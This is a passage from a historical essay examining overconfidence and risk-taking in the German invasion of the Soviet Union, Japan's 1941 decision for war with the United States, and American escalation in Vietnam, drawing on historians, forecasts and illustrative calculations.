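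Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, repeatedly argued that Germany should defeat Britain first, and warned in November 1940 that nobody could foresee where a war with the Soviet Union would end. He also wanted more money for submarines, so Hitler had some reason to discount his advice. Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, who was to command the central attack, had no such interest. In February 1941 he told Hitler that the army could beat the Russians if they stood and fought, but wondered how Germany could make them accept peace. Hitler replied that losing Ukraine, Moscow and Leningrad would surely be enough, and that if it was not, German motorized forces would drive on to the Urals.

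Most of these men thought Germany would win the opening battles but had doubts about what would happen if the Soviets kept fighting. Hitler and Halder made no serious plan for that. Halder knew that the plan relied on a guess that the Red Army would fight west of the two rivers. When a commander asked him whether any facts supported this assumption, he replied, "It might easily turn out different."

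After the war, the generals had reason to exaggerate such doubts and blame Hitler. Davie's *What were the main reasons for the German defeat in the East?* describes how Halder and his team used their historical work to present the army favorably. Blau relied partly on Halder. Megargee finds that the generals broadly agreed with Hitler about the campaign.

### What outsiders expected

The best defence of the German planners is that most British and American officers, who had no wish to flatter the German army, also expected it to win.

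| Who made the forecast | When | How long the Soviets would last |
|---|---|---|
| Marcks | August 1940 | 9 to 17 weeks |
| German chiefs of staff | December 1940 | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Diplomats in Moscow, as the British War Cabinet heard | June 1941 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Most British War Office experts, by hearsay | June 1941 | 10 days |
| General Alan Brooke, by his own later account | June 1941 | 3 or 4 months, possibly slightly longer |
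| US Army intelligence | July 1941 | Less than a year |

The American forecast comes from the War Department's *Strategical Estimate of the Situation* (1941). Dated 18 July, it envisaged that by the following July Germany would have defeated the Soviet Union and occupied it as far as Lake Baikal, in Siberia. A week earlier General Sherman Miles, the acting head of US Army intelligence, had been slightly more hopeful. He wrote in *Strategic Estimate of the Situation* (1941) that the most one could expect was that the Soviet Union would survive "in her distant fastnesses".

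The outsiders had good reasons for thinking this. Stalin's purge of the army, which began in 1937, removed most senior officers and 91% of regimental commanders, by Lytton's figures. When the Red Army invaded Finland, a far smaller country, in November 1939, it advanced very slowly and suffered heavy losses. Germany then defeated France, supposedly the continent's strongest military power, within weeks.

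But the same record contained evidence of Soviet strength. The Red Army had beaten the Japanese in August 1939. In Finland it reorganized in February 1940, changed its tactics and won. The Soviets suffered about 333,000 casualties, but the Finns took only 5,486 prisoners, so Soviet soldiers had kept fighting under terrible conditions. On 31 May 1941 British intelligence rated the Red Army's value for war as low but added that it was at its best in defence and had vast territories to fall back on. It counted 228 divisions, which was closer to the truth than the German figure, and noted a vast reserve of trained men. The British military attaché in Moscow had also predicted that an invasion would probably unite discontented Russians behind the government.

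The outsiders' forecasts support the German forecast less than they seem to, because some were not independent of it. Lytton finds that British opinion on how long the Soviets would last was either guesswork or an echo of the six to eight weeks that the Germans were reported to expect. British intelligence declined to name a figure in its formal papers, and the War Cabinet recorded on 16 June that no foreigner could judge how efficient the Soviet forces were. Lytton thinks the gloomiest predictions came more from awe of the Germans after the fall of France than from contempt for the Soviets.

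The British also acted as if they might be wrong. On 22 June Churchill told General John Dill, the head of the British army, that he supposed the Russians would be "rounded up in hordes". That evening he publicly offered them technical and economic help. Churchill also had political reasons for the offer but, unlike Hitler, he did not stake his country's safety on a Soviet collapse.

### What a well-calibrated planner would have concluded

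In the spring of 1941, a planner could reasonably have expected Germany to win enormous battles, but should have been much less sure that these victories would bring down the Soviet government. Germany did win such battles, capturing more than 600,000 soldiers around Kiev in September and more than 685,000 on the way to Moscow in October.

Marcks thought the weather would be suitable for the campaign from mid-May to mid-October. Hitler attacked Yugoslavia and Greece in April and postponed the Soviet invasion until 22 June, which left about 16 weeks of good weather. In Marcks's slow case, the campaign would take 17 weeks. Even a planner who did not know about the hidden Soviet divisions could therefore see that the army might still be fighting when the autumn rains turned the roads to mud.

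Preparing for winter is insurance against a long campaign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the preparations would use 5 units of resources and prevent the loss of 50 if the army had to fight through the winter. They are worth making if the chance of a winter campaign is above 10%. A planner who was 80% sure of victory by autumn should therefore have prepared, even if he recommended the invasion. Skipping the preparations would make sense only if he was more than 90% sure or had no resources to spare.

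Scarcity explains some of the gaps in Germany's preparations. The army kept 24 divisions in general reserve behind a 900-mile front because it had few others. *Hitler's Soviet delusion*, by bedwards, quotes Glantz and House's estimate that the army had no more than 321,000 trained replacements. It had suffered 179,500 casualties by 3 August, and at that rate the replacements would have run out in early September. A government can have too few reserves because it is desperate, so the shortage does not by itself prove overconfidence.

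Hitler did not think he was desperate. He told Bock in February 1941 that Germany had so much equipment that it had converted some arms factories back to other work. On 11 June, before the invasion, his staff drafted a directive for the period after victory, with attacks on British positions through Egypt, Turkey and possibly Iran. They would hardly have planned to send the same troops to the Middle East if they had thought a second year of war in Russia was a serious possibility.

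The forecasts also narrowed without good reason. Marcks's range was eight weeks wide in August 1940. By December the range had shrunk to two weeks, although Paulus's war game had just given the planners grounds to widen it. Expecting a German victory was reasonable, though wrong, but this degree of certainty was overprecision.

The German army's lack of winter clothing is better evidence of overconfidence in the autumn than in June. Megargee reports that in December the clothing was in depots in Poland, along with building materials and reserves of fuel, but the army could not move it forward. While preparing the October attack on Moscow, the Germans had used their limited transport for fuel and ammunition, betting that one more victory would end the campaign before the cold mattered.

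By then some of Hitler's staff had changed their minds. On 6 August Colonel Walter Warlimont wrote that the army would not reach its objectives in 1941, and on 1 September Hitler approved an assessment that made defeating the Soviet Union the top priority for 1942 if it survived the year. Halder adjusted his expectations much less. In November he proposed that the army advance, as a minimum, to a line at least 150 miles beyond Moscow. His own staff and the army groups objected, and the supply officer of the central army group warned that supplies were precarious. Halder told him that war took "a little luck, too". On 23 November Halder said the army could not fully destroy the enemy that year and added, "Naturally we knew that from the start." This contradicts what he wrote on 3 July, and hindsight bias or embarrassment may explain the remark.

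### Ideology, grain, oil and Britain

Hitler had other reasons to invade. The Nazis regarded the Soviet Union as a racial and political enemy, and in July 1940 General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, told his staff that war between the two systems was inevitable and that Hitler preferred to fight it now. This resembles the argument for an early war in 1914, but the danger was less pressing. Raeder thought the Soviets would not attack for years, and Hitler believed that they feared German power. In May 1941 Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, argued that Soviet policy aimed to avoid a conflict, according to the *Analytical List of Documents* on German-Soviet relations.

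Racial ideology was a reason for the war and a source of German optimism about winning it. German generals thought the Soviet state was a mass of inferior Slavs under Jewish leaders and that one good blow would bring it down. This prejudice was also a form of overplacement. Megargee considers racism the only apparent explanation for why officers who served one dictatorship assumed that another was so fragile. British officers did not share Nazi beliefs, but they also held crude ideas about Slavs and expected a quick Soviet defeat. However, British analysts thought an invasion would strengthen the Soviet government's hold on the territory it kept. Ideology therefore explains more of the German belief that the government would collapse than of the expectation of a quick victory.

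Germany also wanted Ukrainian grain and Caucasian oil. Its leaders remembered the hunger of the First World War and meant to feed Germans at the expense of Soviet civilians. On 8 July, Halder wrote in his diary that Hitler wanted to dispose of the people of Moscow and Leningrad, "which otherwise we shall have to feed during the winter" (History.com, *German general's diary reveals Hitler's plans for Russia*, 2009). But Germany was already getting Soviet grain and oil through trade. Time's *War of the Dinosaurs* observed in 1941 that Hitler now had to fight for resources the world had thought he could get peacefully. An invasion would cut off the deliveries at once, so it made economic sense only if the Germans won quickly and captured the farms and oil wells in working order.

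Germany's hope of defeating Britain also depended on beating the Soviet Union quickly. In July 1940 Hitler concluded that the British were holding out because they expected help from the United States and the Soviet Union. A quick victory would end the hope of Soviet help, but a long campaign would leave Germany fighting on two fronts, a danger that Jodl and Warlimont recognized.

Hitler wanted to attack for these reasons, and he thought he could risk it because he was confident of winning. He said on 31 July 1940 that the campaign made sense only if Germany smashed the Soviet state in one blow. He had first wanted to invade in the autumn of 1940, but postponed the attack when Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel showed him that the Polish roads and railways could not support it and warned of the Russian winter. If Halder had told him that the campaign would probably last two years, Hitler might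 have delayed again or tried Raeder's plan to attack the British in the Mediterranean first. Given his ideology, he would probably still have attacked eventually, so better forecasts would have been more likely to change when and how he invaded than whether he did.

### Stalin's disbelief

While the Germans misjudged their own power and Stalin's, Stalin misjudged Hitler's intentions. He had excellent intelligence that Germany was about to attack, yet on 21 June, according to Weapons and Warfare, he apparently dismissed a warning from his ambassador in Berlin as British disinformation. His suspicion had some basis because, as War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake* points out, Britain would gain if Germany and the Soviet Union fought. Even British intelligence still thought on 5 June that the two countries were more likely to keep collaborating than to fight.

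Stalin had reason to doubt that Germany would attack, but he was too sure it would not, and he left his frontier troops unready. The Germans caught some of them asleep in their billets. The surprise helped the invaders win the rapid victories that persuaded Halder, eleven days into the invasion, that the campaign was practically over.

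## Japan's attack on the United States, 1941

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft bombed the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. Within hours Japan also attacked the Philippines and British Malaya. It surrendered in August 1945. Smethurst (2020), in *Planning for War*, estimates that American output in the mid-1930s was almost five times Japan's, and American manufacturing nine times. Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could defeat the United States, and some said so in the meetings that led to war. Hitler and his generals, by contrast, had expected to beat the Soviet Union quickly.

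### Oil and the autumn conferences

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and depended on American oil. In late July 1941 it moved troops into southern French Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets and began to require licences for oil exports. Moriyama explains in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that American officials issued licences but gave the Japanese no way to pay, which amounted to an embargo.

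The Japanese army and navy had earlier concluded, partly from decoded foreign telegrams, that they could avoid a decisive confrontation if they left British territory and the Dutch East Indies alone. They misjudged how the Americans would react, and the embargo put them under pressure to decide on war while they still had oil.

On 5 September Emperor Hirohito questioned the heads of the army and navy staffs in front of the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe. According to Konoe's memoirs, later published in the *Hearings* of the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, General Hajime Sugiyama of the army said that operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. The emperor reminded him that in 1937 he had promised to finish the war in China within about a month. Sugiyama blamed China's vast interior, and the emperor replied that the Pacific was boundless.

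Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the navy's staff, supported Sugiyama by comparing Japan to a gravely ill patient. He said the patient might slowly decline without an operation, while an operation would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) puts the operation's chance of success at 30%, but Konoe's account gives no figure. Konoe wrote after the defeat and had reason to present himself as a man of peace, so his memoirs may not be fully reliable.

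Nagano made a similar argument, without the surgery comparison, at the next day's Imperial Conference, a formal meeting in the emperor's presence. In his speech, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, he warned that Japan's oil was running down daily and that by late 1942 it would struggle to oppose American forces. He thought Japan would probably win a great naval battle near its own bases. But he expected the Americans to then fight a long war using their superior industry, and Japan had no way to invade their country or break their will. He said that if Japan quickly seized the resources of Southeast Asia, what followed would depend on its total strength and "the development of the world situation".

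The conference resolved to finish preparing for war by the end of October while negotiations continued, according to *Data commentary* from JACAR, Japan's digital archive of historical records. Others in the navy shared Nagano's doubts. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the main fleet, had told Konoe in 1940 that he could fight well for six months or a year but had no confidence in a second or third year. *Japan's Conduct in the Second World War* (Minato, 2000) describes official plans as slightly more hopeful. The planners thought Japan could fight on equal terms for two years and made no forecast beyond that.

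On 12 October Konoe argued for more negotiation. According to JACAR, the army minister, General Hideki Tojo, saw no prospect of a settlement, while the navy minister, Admiral Koshiro Oikawa, gave no clear opinion and left the decision to Konoe. Konoe resigned within days, and Tojo succeeded him. Shingetsu News Agency's *Hideki Tojo and the Option for Total War* (2024) reports that Tojo rated Japan's chances higher than many other senior officials did.

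### The Total War Research Institute

That same summer, officials at the Total War Research Institute, a school in Tokyo that the cabinet had set up in 1940, had acted out a war with the United States. The students played the ministers of an imaginary Japanese government. *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1* uses letters instead of country names, but most of the countries are easy to recognize.

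In the exercise, Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies in November 1941 and captured oil there. The mock cabinet then split over whether to attack the United States. Its premier urged caution, but the supreme command insisted, and Japan attacked in December. By March, air raids had burned down 32,000 houses in Tokyo. The scenario gave Japan a great victory over the main American fleet, yet American air and submarine attacks kept growing. By July, some ministers doubted that the country could supply the forces for another war, against the Soviet Union.

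In *Reflection by Prime Minister*, written in October 2025, the Japanese prime minister Shigeru Ishiba said the institute had predicted that Japan would inevitably lose. The writer Naoki Inose, who interviewed former students for a 1983 book, reports that the students presented this conclusion to Konoe and Tojo in late August. By his account, Tojo replied that it was only a desk exercise, and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 but had won.

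The man who supervised the exercise was less clearly against war. Prosecutors read parts of his critique, dated 28 August, to the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946), which tried Japan's wartime leaders. He said the students had at one stage decided on war too lightly and should have looked harder for a way to avoid it. But he also regretted that they had not decided to attack soon afterwards, when the Soviet border was unusually quiet.

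Kazuo Horiba, a former member of the institute's staff, told the court that the government had not used the institute's work. He may have played down its importance, because the prosecutors were using its exercises as evidence that Japan had planned a war of aggression. Still, the warning does not seem to have changed the government's policy. If Inose is right about Tojo's reply, Tojo was relying on a single victory, which the army had given even odds. That victory was little evidence of whether Japan would win a war at worse odds.

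### Gambling to avoid a sure loss

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which may explain such gambles. They asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% chose it.

Writers on war often explain Japan's gamble by loss aversion, which strictly means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. But people take such gambles because twice the loss causes less than twice the pain, which is a related but separate effect.

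Suppose, using invented numbers, that Japan's leaders count their position before the embargo as zero. Accepting American terms would cost them 60 for certain. War offers a 30% chance of getting back to zero and a 70% chance of losing 100. It therefore costs 70 on average, and a government that went by averages would accept the terms. But suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root:

- Accepting the terms hurts √60, or about 7.7.
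- War hurts 0.7 × √100, or 7.

The leaders choose war. Loss aversion in the strict sense does not affect this choice, because doubling the pain of every loss doubles both figures.

The result depends on which outcome the leaders count as zero. If they had already come to terms with the American demands, accepting them would have a value of zero. War would offer a 30% chance of gaining 60 and a 70% chance of losing another 40. Its value would be 0.3 × √60 − 0.7 × √40, or about −2.1, so they would choose peace.

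The political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro applied prospect theory to Japan's decisions in *Balancing Risks* (2004), and the economic historian Kuniaki Makino did so in a 2018 book on the economists who studied the coming war for the army. Nagano's comparison with surgery fits the theory well, because he weighed a slow decline against a risky chance of recovery. But critics such as the political scientist Jack Levy point out that a historian who knows what a government did can easily pick a zero point that explains it. People in the experiments also knew the exact odds and chose alone, whereas Japan's leaders had to guess the odds and decide as a group.

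A government that went by averages might also have chosen war if it expected to lose more than 70 by giving way. That would be the same rational pessimism that Harrison sees in Berlin in 1914. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) adds that weakness alone does not explain why a country attacks, because it worsens the country's prospects in war as well as in peace. Either way, one has to explain why Japan's leaders thought peace would be so bad.

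Nagano and Tojo had some reason to fear that peace on American terms would ruin Japan, but they were probably too sure of it. Without oil the navy would eventually be useless, and the Americans wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China, which the army refused to do. However, on 24 July President Roosevelt had offered to help Japan get goods from Indochina if it withdrew from there, and accepting a wider settlement might have restored the oil trade. Mitsumasa Yonai, an admiral and former prime minister, warned his colleagues not to bring on ruin by trying to avoid a gradual decline.

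### Where overconfidence came in

Even leaders willing to gamble need some hope of success. In the example, leaders who feel losses in proportion to their square root prefer war only if the chance of success is above about 23%. A government that compares average outcomes needs a chance above 40%. If the evidence supported only a 15% chance, both would have to overestimate their chances to choose war.

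Japan's planners hoped for a negotiated peace. According to Minato, they thought the Americans would soon offer one after some early defeats because of racial conflict, the antiwar movement and the political influence of women. They also hoped that one of the Allies would drop out because the Soviet Union collapsed, Germany occupied Britain or China decided to stop fighting. They did not consider that Germany or Italy might collapse. Matsumoto's *Decisive Battle and Peace* finds that Japan's leaders pictured the war ending like the war with Russia in 1905, when Japan made peace after winning major battles.

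Many Americans did want to stay out of the war. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended conscripts' service by a single vote. Japan was counting on Americans to tire of the war, but a surprise attack on an American base would enrage them and was likely to unite the country. Smethurst notes that the leaders who chose war did not settle how to begin it, and that the navy decided to attack Pearl Harbor without consulting the army.

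Trusting in a German victory had been more reasonable in the summer, when most British and American officers also expected the Soviet Union to fall. Even then, Konoe says, he told his army and navy ministers on 4 August that Germany had no chance of completely defeating Britain and America, and that some people expected a stalemate in Russia. The Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor just as the Red Army was beginning to drive the Germans back from Moscow. The expectation of German victory was the clearest case of overprecision in Japan's plans, because Japan's hopes depended heavily on it.

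Some officers may also have overrated Japanese courage. The army kept the bayonet charge as its main tactic from 1909 to 1945, and officers claimed that such charges had beaten Russia. Smethurst is unsure how far they believed in Japan's superior spirit. He thinks they knew Japan could not win, but he allows that their belief in Japanese spirit affected their judgement and that some wanted the promotions war would bring.

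### Why nobody stopped the drift to war

Konoe could not order the armed forces to give way. The army and navy staffs answered to the emperor, and a single dissenting minister could block the cabinet or bring it down. The two services were equal and independent, and *Japanese Policy and Strategy Mid War* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1959) notes that no person or group could force a decision on the others.

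According to Moriyama, officials dealt with this by writing long, contradictory policies that gave each side something and put off the real choice. In July, for example, the government adopted a policy that included a statement that Japan would not shrink from war with Britain and America. Moriyama considers this statement a bluff to win over the foreign minister, because most of the army and navy were not prepared for such a war. The September conference likewise decided both to negotiate and to prepare for war.

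Oikawa might have stopped the move toward war on 12 October by saying that the navy could not win. Historians often suggest that he kept quiet because the navy had long justified its budget by the need to fight the United States. Politicians had also learned to fear the military's supporters. Ishiba notes that ultranationalists and young officers had assassinated three sitting prime ministers over about 15 years.

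Konoe tried to get around the deadlock by proposing to meet Roosevelt. Moriyama explains that if they reached a compromise, the emperor was to issue an edict silencing Konoe's opponents in Japan. The meeting never took place because the Americans wanted to settle the main issues first. The emperor might not have held out for peace. Legion Magazine reports that the diaries of his grand chamberlain, Saburo Hyakutake, portray him as torn but ultimately a strong supporter of war.

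Deadlocked governments often do nothing, but Japan's leaders thought they could not wait because their oil was running out. Japan's political system made it hard for doubters to stop the war, but it does not explain why Tojo and others wanted one. A more realistic view of Germany's prospects would have given the doubters a stronger case.

### Why the Americans were surprised

The Americans also misjudged the danger at Pearl Harbor. Plous notes that the psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the term "groupthink", blamed this on overconfidence. Janis argued that Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet there, and his advisers kept reassuring one another that they were safe. On 2 December, when the main Japanese carriers were already on their way to Hawaii, Kimmel's intelligence officer told him that he had lost track of them. Kimmel asked, apparently as a joke, whether they could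 be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near Honolulu, without the officer knowing.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave a different explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She argued that the Americans had many signals of an attack but could not pick them out from the "noise", the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. In September, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in the harbour. American codebreakers read the message in October, but Japanese agents were reporting on ships in other ports too. The message's importance is much easier to see now that we know where the attack came.

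Moriyama shows that American leaders also misread messages they did notice. On 1 July the Japanese foreign minister sent telegrams for the German government explaining why Japan would not immediately join its war on the Soviet Union. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, took them as proof that Japan and Germany were working together to deceive the United States. He was too sure of this reading, but it made him expect more aggression from Japan, so it cannot explain why Pearl Harbor surprised him.

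American officials did not generally assume that Japan would stay at peace. An intelligence estimate of 17 October, in U.S. Congress' *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*, said Japan might strike "at the most opportune time" and wherever it would gain most. On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. Japan attacked all three that December. Because Washington was right that war was near and about several of the targets, Wohlstetter's explanation is more convincing in Washington's case than a general charge of overconfidence.

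Janis's explanation fits the commanders in Hawaii better, although they too had been told to look elsewhere. Kimmel had too few patrol aircraft to search in every direction for long. General Walter Short, who commanded the army's forces in Hawaii, received a warning of his own on 27 November and took it to mean that he should guard against sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that sentries could protect them, which made them easier for the Japanese to bomb.

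## The American war in Vietnam

After France's defeat in Indochina in 1954, a communist government in Hanoi ruled North Vietnam and an anticommunist one in Saigon, supported by the United States, ruled the South. Guerrillas known as the Viet Cong fought the Saigon government with help from the North. President John F. Kennedy sent thousands of American military advisers. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965, landed the first combat troops the same month and approved a large ground war in July. By early 1968 about half a million American troops were in Vietnam. The last left in 1973, and the North won the war in 1975. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died.

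Some writers think American leaders entered the war because they overestimated their power, as Hitler's generals did in 1941. Others think the presidents doubted they could win but fought because losing looked worse than fighting, which would make them more like the Japanese admirals.

### The case for overconfidence

In *The March of Folly*, Barbara Tuchman blamed the war partly on an illusion of omnipotence, the belief that a country as strong as the United States could get its way in Asia. The political scientist Dominic Johnson (2004) compares Vietnam with three other crises in *Who dares wins*. He argues that positive illusions led American leaders to overestimate themselves, underestimate their enemy and fight against unreasonable odds.

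Faith in bombing is the best-documented of these illusions. In 1967 the historian Arthur Schlesinger described the theory that the Americans would keep increasing the pain until the North Vietnamese decided the war was not worth it. According to the Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, officials had high hopes in March 1965 that bombing would quickly persuade the North to negotiate, but their optimism began to fade after a month. Walt Rostow, a State Department official who favoured bombing, suppressed a report by government planners who argued that it would not work. *US fights not for freedom*, Palaima's (2005) review of Dominic Johnson's book, adds that the planners' arguments never reached the president.

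Bombing also seemed easy to control. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, expected it to be quick and cheap and to keep civilians in charge, according to *'I Made Mistakes'* (2019), a history of his Vietnam policy. Officials could stop it almost as easily as they had started it, but they knew troops would be hard to withdraw. However, the bombers' airfields needed guards. On 8 March 3,500 marines landed to protect the base at Da Nang. In early April Johnson let them take a more active part in the fighting. In July he approved a force of 44 American and allied battalions, which General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, would use to hunt the enemy across the South.

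Tuchman argued that these men knew of the obstacles and went ahead anyway. Doing so was folly, but it doesn't necessarily show that they were overconfident.

### The stalemate machine

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the Pentagon Papers and leaked them to the press in 1971, set out to explain why presidents would do this. Schlesinger had described the war as a series of small steps, each of which looked like the last one needed. Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, replied that the presidents had acted as if they were following a few simple rules, which together produced a "stalemate machine":

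1. South Vietnam comes close to collapse. The president's first rule is not to lose it to the communists before the next election.
2. His second rule is to avoid drastic measures unless he needs them to obey the first. These include bombing the North, sending combat troops, calling up the reserves, invading the North and using nuclear weapons.
3. He therefore takes only as many of these measures as he needs to make defeat very unlikely in the next six months. He also avoids anything that would look like giving up on eventual victory.
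4. The new effort stops the decline. Officials have publicly promised progress, so they begin to report it, and after a while they believe it. The government adopts more ambitious aims and accepts rising costs.
5. The communists match the American effort and the crisis returns. Defeat would now be more embarrassing, because the United States has invested more, so the president escalates again.

In this account, escalation produces overconfidence only at the fourth step. That overconfidence can then make the war more expensive, but it does not explain why the president first escalated.

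Ellsberg worked out the rules from decisions he already knew about, so their fit is unsurprising. Officials' private writings and conversations are a better test. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers project, and Richard Betts examined that record in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). They concluded that presidents were deeply pessimistic when they made their main escalations. Optimism was rare and brief, and the presidents usually did less than their advisers told them victory required. They feared that a defeat would encourage the Soviet Union and China. They also feared the reaction at home, remembering how the communist victory in China in 1949 had ruined Harry Truman politically and set off Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed traitors.

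### Kennedy's advisers, 1961 to 1963

In 1961 the Viet Cong controlled much of the countryside, and a task force told Kennedy that the situation was "critical but not hopeless". In *The Desperate Proposal Pattern*, Ellsberg (1999) drew on that year's documents to show that officials often won approval by arguing that their plan was the only one with any chance of winning. An official can argue this without claiming that the chance is good. Admiral Nagano had argued for war in much the same way in 1941.

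Kennedy sent more advisers but no combat units. The Viet Cong were quieter in 1962, and many American officials came to believe that the policy was working. General Paul Harkins, who commanded the American forces in Saigon, did not want defeatist reports from his officers and preferred the cheerful accounts of the South Vietnamese. Officers who saw how weak the South Vietnamese army was lost their influence. In August 1963 the journalist David Halberstam wrote in *The New York Times* that the war was going badly. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the truth was "precisely the opposite". That October they objected to a bleak State Department intelligence report, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, apologized for it, although the report was right.

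The White House announced in October that the United States could finish most of its military task by the end of 1965. On 21 December McNamara told President Johnson that the situation in the countryside had probably been deteriorating since July, and blamed distorted Vietnamese reports for the delay in recognizing this.

McNamara and the generals were clearly overconfident in 1963, because they had evidence that the war was going badly and attacked the people who supplied it. Kennedy seems to have been less sure. When a general and a diplomat returned from the same four-day trip with opposite reports, he asked whether they had visited the same country. But he had increased the number of advisers before this optimism took hold, and its main effect was to make officials plan to bring them home. It may also have done harm by hiding the decline for several months, when the Americans had fewer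 troops and less prestige at stake than they did later.

### The decisions of 1965

Johnson hesitated before escalating. After winning the 1964 election he rejected several requests for air strikes, according to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, and agreed only in February 1965, when the Viet Cong raided an airfield at Pleiku and hit many American aircraft.

On 7 February his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, argued for sustained bombing in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Bundy wrote that defeat appeared inevitable within the next year or so unless the United States did something new, and that "at its very best" the struggle would be long. In an annex, he put the chance that bombing would succeed between 25% and 75%, a range too wide to be called overprecise, and argued that bombing would be worth doing even if it failed.

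The president sounded even gloomier. On 26 February he told McNamara by telephone that nothing would be as bad as losing, but he saw no way of winning. That spring he told his wife, "I can't get out. I can't finish it with what I have got." Gelb and Betts treat this remark as evidence that he felt trapped. It could also mean that he hoped to finish the war with more troops.

By June the South Vietnamese army was close to collapse and another Saigon government had fallen. Westmoreland asked for 41,000 more combat troops at once and 52,000 later, according to University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*. Several people left forecasts from that year:

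| Who | When | Forecast | Advice or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGeorge Bundy | February | Bombing has a 25% to 75% chance of success | Bomb the North |
| President Johnson | February | No way of winning in sight | Bomb the North, and later send troops |
| John McCone, director of the CIA | April | Ground troops will get stuck in a war they cannot win | Don't send them to fight without much heavier bombing |
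| George Ball, under secretary of state | June | No assurance that more troops will achieve American aims | Stop at 72,000 troops and prepare to leave |
| John McNaughton, McNamara's adviser on Vietnam | Mid-1965 | 50% chance of success by 1968 with more than 400,000 troops | Send them |
| General Westmoreland | Mid-1965 | Defeat of the enemy by the end of 1967, given enough troops | Send 44 battalions, then more |
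| McNamara | July | Success is likely | Send them |
| McNamara | November | Even odds of a military stand-off in early 1967, even with more troops | Send more |

McNaughton was recommending the war even though he gave the United States a 20% chance of success by 1966, 40% by 1967 and 50% by 1968. He thought the chance that South Vietnam would collapse would rise from 10% to 20% over the same period.

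His superior, McNamara, sounded more hopeful. In the July memo, *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* (1965), he called the plan "likely to bring about a success in Vietnam", but added that the Viet Cong might respond by going back to guerrilla warfare, against which American troops would be of little use. By November he no longer expected early success, as he recalled in *Actions Recommended for Vietnam* (1966), but he still wanted to send more troops.

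Westmoreland and McNaughton both favoured a large ground war, although only Westmoreland was confident, and Johnson approved one despite his own doubts. This supports Ellsberg, and Gelb and Betts, because it suggests that officials would have escalated whether or not they were optimistic.

However, the private pessimism is weaker evidence than it first appears. Bundy was pessimistic about the existing policy, as he had to be to argue for a new one. Gelb and Betts themselves note that officials described the present in bleak terms to win approval for their plans, and that morale in Washington rose in the spring of 1965 simply because the government was finally doing something. The Pentagon Papers could not establish exactly what Johnson and McNamara expected in July, but cite many signs that both were ready for a long war.

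The officials who expected bombing to work quickly had less excuse. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs staged two war games, SIGMA I and SIGMA II, in which officers and officials played the American and North Vietnamese governments. In both, bombing the North failed to make its leaders abandon the war in the South. Bundy took part in the second. The games gave reason to doubt that bombing would work fast, though they were not proof, since Americans were guessing how the North Vietnamese would react. By 20 April 1965 McNamara, Westmoreland and other senior men agreed that the North was unlikely to give up within six months and that bombing alone would not be enough. Johnson approved the ground war three months later, so he was not counting on bombing to win it. But overconfidence in bombing had already contributed to the landing of the first marines.

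Westmoreland's forecast was the most overconfident. The CIA and other intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated that the communists would match any increase in American troops, and Ellsberg points out that they were right. If the communists did match each increase, Westmoreland could not know how many troops he would need. Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon and a former general, expected Westmoreland's offensive strategy to achieve little more than a cheaper plan to hold areas along the coast would. If Johnson had accepted Taylor's view, he might have fought a smaller war.

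Ball, the most famous dissenter, was right about the ground war but not about everything. In early 1966, his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* warned that sustained bombing of the North would "more than likely" lead to war with China. Johnson resumed the bombing, and China did not enter the war in the way Ball feared. Johnson could not assume that the most pessimistic adviser was the best judge.

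### The optimism of 1967

By 1967 the Americans had removed the immediate danger of defeat, and officials began to talk of winning. In May a senior Marine general, Leonard Chapman, said he had no doubt that the United States was winning. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington, "I see progress as I travel all over Vietnam."

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, the communists attacked across South Vietnam. They suffered heavy losses, but the size of the offensive stunned Americans who had heard for months that the enemy was weakening. On 31 March Johnson restricted the bombing and announced that he would not run for re-election.

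Some of the 1967 optimism was sincere. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that he and most of his advisers had felt confident early that year. He also recalled McNamara telling him that summer that the war was not a stalemate, and that for the first time McNamara was convinced the Americans could achieve their goals. Yet McNamara's memos from the period, published in The New York Times' *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study* (1971), show growing disillusionment. In October 1966 he had warned that the war would probably not reach a satisfactory end within two years. Either McNamara changed his mind more than once or he told Johnson what Johnson wanted to hear.

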